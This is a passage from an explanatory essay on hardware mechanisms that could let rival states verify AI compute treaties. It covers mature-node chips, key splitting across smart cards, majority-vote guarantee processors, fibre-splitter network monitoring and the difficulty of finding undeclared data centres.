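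Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chip in the socket is an old 6502. Factories make the design today, and at 180 nm a forger could fit more than a million gates into the area of the original 3.9 by 4.3 millimetre die, hundreds of times as many as the real chip contains. Kütt and Glaser leave this check for future work and suggest X-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's age. It should be one of the easier checks, because the original's features are about 8 micrometres wide and an ordinary microscope would show the difference once someone had opened the package. The newer parts on the cards, such as the converter that digitises the pulses, also need checking.

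A 6502 could even run a licence check, though slowly. Checking a common type of signature takes about 4,000 multiplications of 256-bit numbers. The 6502 handles 8 bits at a time and has no multiply instruction, so each of these would take about 1,000 smaller multiplications of perhaps 100 cycles each. The whole check would take around 400 million cycles, or about seven minutes at 1 MHz. That would be tolerable for a licence that lasts a day, but far too slow for location verification, where each millisecond of delay matters.

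A chip's age helps less in an AI accelerator than in a warhead inspection. Both sides watch the device during an inspection, but an accelerator stays with its owner for years. The 6502's wires are several micrometres wide and easy to probe, so it would be a poor place to keep a secret key. A regulator could have a mature-node foundry make new chips from an old, well-understood design. This would preserve assurance about the designer's motives but not the manufacturer's. Inspectors would then have to compare the new chips with the drawing, though at 180 nm they would have only about a hundredth of a square millimetre of circuitry to check.

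### Splitting a key between suppliers

A chip's simplicity doesn't reveal whether someone copied its key during manufacture. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by never putting the whole key in one chip. They built a board of 120 smart cards in 40 groups of three, with each card in a group from a different manufacturer. A thief or dishonest manufacturer has to compromise all three cards in a group to learn its key.

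To create a key, each card chooses a secret number *x<sub>i</sub>* and calculates *Y<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>G*, where *G* is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. This calculation is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The group's public key is the sum

*Y* = *Y*<sub>1</sub> + *Y*<sub>2</sub> + *Y*<sub>3</sub> = (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>)*G*.

The matching private key is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>, but no card ever adds the three numbers together.

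A dishonest third card could wait for the other two to announce their values and then announce *Y*<sub>3</sub> = *zG* − *Y*<sub>1</sub> − *Y*<sub>2</sub>. The public key would then be *zG*, and the card would have the private key, *z*. To prevent this, every card first publishes a fingerprint of its *Y<sub>i</sub>* and reveals the value only after it has received the others' fingerprints. If a card then changes its value, the value no longer matches the fingerprint, and the other cards stop.

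The cards sign in a similar way. Each returns *s<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − *ex<sub>i</sub>*, where *r<sub>i</sub>* is a secret used only once and *e* depends on the message. The host computer adds the three answers to get one signature, which anyone can check against *Y*.

Splitting the key reduced speed very little because the cards work at the same time. A signature took about 517 milliseconds and a decryption about 119, and neither time rose noticeably as the researchers enlarged a group from one card to ten. With all 40 groups working, the board completed 77 signatures or 315 decryptions a second. The signing figures exclude some preparation that the cards can do in advance. Creating a key took about 0.3 seconds longer with three cards than with one.

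Such a group could hold the attestation key for an AI accelerator, with one card from each rival state and one from a third country. The cards would be too slow for location verification unless the server could safely subtract the signing time. Otherwise, a delay of 517 milliseconds adds about 77,500 km to the distance limit, so the limit would not rule out any place on Earth. A dedicated signing circuit would be much faster.

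The scheme also doesn't ensure that signed statements are true. Mavroudis and colleagues point out that a compromised host computer with permission to use the cards couldn't extract the key but could have the cards sign false statements. With governance circuitry, the chip's owner runs the host, so the cards would need their own reliable way to measure what the accelerator is doing.

### Unanimity or a majority

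Licence checks can be divided between suppliers too. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an accelerator could have guarantee processors from several manufacturers, all running the same instructions, and compare their answers on the device. Three processors could decide by majority vote. If one gives a false answer, the other two outvote it, but two that give the same false answer control the result.

Suppose an accelerator has *n* processors and runs only if at least *k* approve. Faking an approval takes *k* dishonest processors, and blocking a legitimate approval takes *n* − *k* + 1.

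| Rule | Dishonest processors needed to fake approval | Dishonest processors needed to block use |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 |
| Both of two | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All of three | 3 | 1 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |

The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. A designer with a fixed number of processors can therefore make approvals harder to fake only by making the accelerator easier to block. Mavroudis and colleagues faced the same choice with keys. To keep the key as safe as possible, they required all three cards and accepted that any one could stop the group from working.

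Adding processors helps only if they come from suppliers that would not cooperate in an attack. If one state's foundries made three of five processors, that state would control the vote. Two rival states can't form a useful majority on their own, so they have to either require both processors to agree or find a third supplier that each trusts not to side with the other. Such a supplier is much easier to find at 180 nm than at the leading edge.

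Mature nodes also keep the cost down. At the 2017 prices, three mask sets at 180 nm would cost $315,000, or $31.50 for each of 10,000 accelerators. At 28 nm they would cost $6.75 million, or $675 each. Each foundry would also need its own layout.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose the two-processor version for a world of two rival blocs. Each bloc designs and makes one processor, and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie estimate that duplicating the security hardware might raise its cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the accelerator's cost. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude.

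Something still has to compare the answers, and an attacker who controls the comparison doesn't need to corrupt either processor. Aarne and Petrie would protect the comparison with an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps made of one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They leave the circuit for later work. In the simplest circuit, each processor controls its own switch, and the two switches are in series on a line that the accelerator needs, so there is no separate comparer. For a majority of three, the designer could use three parallel paths, one for each pair of processors, with two switches on each path. Both blocs could easily inspect a handful of large switches, but an owner could bridge them with a piece of wire, so the enclosure would still be necessary.

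The processors also have to work from the same information. If each generated its own random number for a licence request, no licence would be valid for all of them. Instead, they could each generate a number, publish fingerprints of the numbers, and then reveal the numbers and combine them. The result is unpredictable if at least one of the numbers is, so a weakened generator like the one Becker and colleagues designed would no longer be enough to make old licences work again.

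Analog signals are harder to handle because three processors with their own converters would read slightly different values from the same crossbar, and a compromised processor could report false values within the tolerance allowed for those differences. If the processors shared one converter, its maker could feed false readings to all three. The processors should therefore monitor the digital side of the accelerator wherever possible.

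### Shared flaws and sabotage

Using several suppliers protects against separate acts of dishonesty, but not against a mistake that every supplier makes. Mavroudis and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of chips is secure as 1 − *q<sup>k</sup>*, where *q* is the chance that any one chip has failed and *k* is the number of chips. If *q* is 10 per cent, a group of three has a 99.9 per cent chance of being secure. This assumes that the chips fail independently. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a flaw shared by all the chips, the group's chance of being secure can't exceed 99 per cent, however many chips the designer adds.

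Different chips can realistically share the same flaw. The signing error that Roche found affected Infineon chips from four process generations. The cards on the Mavroudis board came from different makers but ran the same application, and the researchers assumed its developer was trustworthy. Two states could write separate programs from one specification, but any error in the specification would affect both.

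Either state might also suspect the other of deliberately weakening the specification. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA did this to two US encryption standards. They suggest adapting an open design such as OpenTitan, with an international review that has to justify each choice, or creating a new design jointly if some states remain suspicious. They expect this to be easier for the processor's logic than for the enclosure, because mathematical proofs can establish a good deal about logic but very little about physical defences.

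Sabotage is harder to deal with. When both processors must agree, neither bloc can fake an approval, but either can stop the accelerator. For a Chinese owner, a US-made processor with that power would be the kind of kill switch that the regulator accused Nvidia of hiding. The owner could block outside messages to the processor, but a certain date or a rare pattern in the data could still trigger a trojan. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several processors may increase the risk that one of them sabotages the accelerator.

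If each bloc's data centres depended on the other's processors, fear of retaliation might discourage an attack. The deterrent would be weak if one bloc had far more accelerators to lose, or if a war had already begun. Another option is to let an accelerator keep running for, say, 30 days after its processors disagree, while joint inspectors replace the faulty one. This would limit the damage from sabotage but would give a cheat a month of unlicensed computing.

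Accidental faults would also lock chips. If each processor made one random error in ten years, 10,000 accelerators with two processors each would have a total of five or six false lockouts a day. Repeating the check before locking would prevent most of them. A majority vote among three processors would also tolerate these errors, which is a good reason to prefer it when the states can find an acceptable third supplier.

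Another of Aarne and Petrie's ideas is for each bloc to build the enclosures around the chips that the other bloc uses, so that the builder wants the enclosures to be hard to defeat. They reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

### Doing without a mutually trusted chip

Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends giving very low priority to general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. He cites the long failure to build trusted electronics for warhead inspections, where nothing beyond very simple chips has succeeded. He also says doping trojans are nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. That overstates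 the difficulty, since Sugawara and colleagues showed that such a microscope can distinguish the dopants, but nobody could check a whole leading-edge accelerator this way.

In his system each state trusts only its own chips, and both inspect a few analog parts that control where information goes. The main part is an optical splitter, made by fusing glass fibres so that a beam of light continues along two paths. It contains no logic to corrupt, and an inspector can examine it with a microscope.

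The monitoring works in two stages. Devices on the data centre's network cables record fingerprints of all the traffic and send them to the inspecting state. A splitter gives the owner an identical copy of what leaves, and the owner recalculates the fingerprints to check that they contain nothing else. Later, the inspecting state picks some fingerprints at random. The owner must supply the matching data to a sealed room in the data centre, where each state's own computers repeat the calculation and check it against the agreed rules. Only a verdict reached by both sets of computers can leave the room.

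A compromised device might still send a hidden message in the timing or colour of its light. The owner therefore converts the outgoing signal to electricity and back to light, which removes these variations. A second splitter lets the inspecting state confirm that the content is unchanged.

This system also requires two rivals' machines to agree, but a disagreement only delays a report and starts an investigation while the accelerators keep running. The foreign equipment is therefore much less useful as a kill switch. But the system can only detect a violation, whereas a licence check could prevent one. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally under 1 per cent. He presents it as a draft for experts to correct, and nobody has yet tested the complete system against a determined opponent.

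Checking a chip's output by recomputing it would work poorly for analog accelerators, because the inspecting computers have to reproduce the output exactly and an analog chip gives slightly different answers each time. Inspectors could accept small differences, but an owner could then hide information in them. If each output number could hide one bit, a chip that produced a million numbers a second could secretly send a million bits a second. Digital neuromorphic chips such as Akida and Loihi 2 avoid this problem if their designers make every run repeatable.

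In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful about purpose-built hardware. They conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes resembles Cankaya's, with network devices that record fingerprints of the traffic. The checking would take place in a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together.

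Harack and colleagues share his doubts about adding new governance functions to leading AI chips, which they expect to be slow, politically difficult and nearly impossible to verify. But they think states could agree on narrow-purpose chips outside the accelerator, either by testing them without damage or by making them together in an older factory. Such devices might take only several months of concentrated work to design, build and deploy. They still list joint production, at both old and new factories, among the subjects that need more research.

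The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether rivals can trust a small, single-purpose digital chip. The Bochum results support the Oxford view for a circuit that holds no secrets, because a licensing block at 180 nm is small enough to inspect thoroughly. Cankaya's caution is more justified for anything that stores a key or runs changeable software. Splitting the key between suppliers would reduce that risk, but the states would still have to agree on who supplies the chips and who writes the programs.

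### Guards, inspectors and undeclared sites

Both sides of this argument expect that people will have to watch the electronics. The proposals differ in how much they rely on the device and how much on guards.

| Proposal | Physical access | Undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie | The owner holds the device in a protective enclosure, and inspectors make random visits | Registers of chips, factories and data centres, backed by intelligence agencies |
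| Cankaya | Constant monitoring of entrances, cables and stray signals, with random inspection of analog parts | Network devices cover only the sites where inspectors have installed them |
| Harack and colleagues | Both states inspect all relevant hardware, then monitor it continuously | Satellites and intelligence work limit what a state can hide |

Constant guarding is practical for a data centre with tens of thousands of accelerators, but not for the neuromorphic and analog chips that go into cameras, cars and factory equipment. Those chips would have to protect their own governance circuitry, or a treaty would have to exempt them. Aarne and Petrie expect that states could exempt consumer graphics chips if they prevented anyone from collecting large numbers of them. The same approach seems reasonable for small unconventional chips today.

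Undeclared sites are a weakness for every proposal. Aarne and Petrie accept that proving a government has no secret data centre would be very hard, but they hope a census could reduce the unaccounted-for computing power to a tolerable level, partly because a small number of companies hold most AI chips. Inspectors could not rely on a similar concentration among the factories that make 180 nm chips.

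Efficient analog hardware could also be harder to find. Intelligence agencies can look for large buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. If analog chips used a hundredth of the energy of GPUs for the same work, as some developers hope, a job that now needs 100 megawatts would need one. A site of that size could pass for an ordinary commercial building, and the voting processors and fibre splitters in declared data centres would not detect it.
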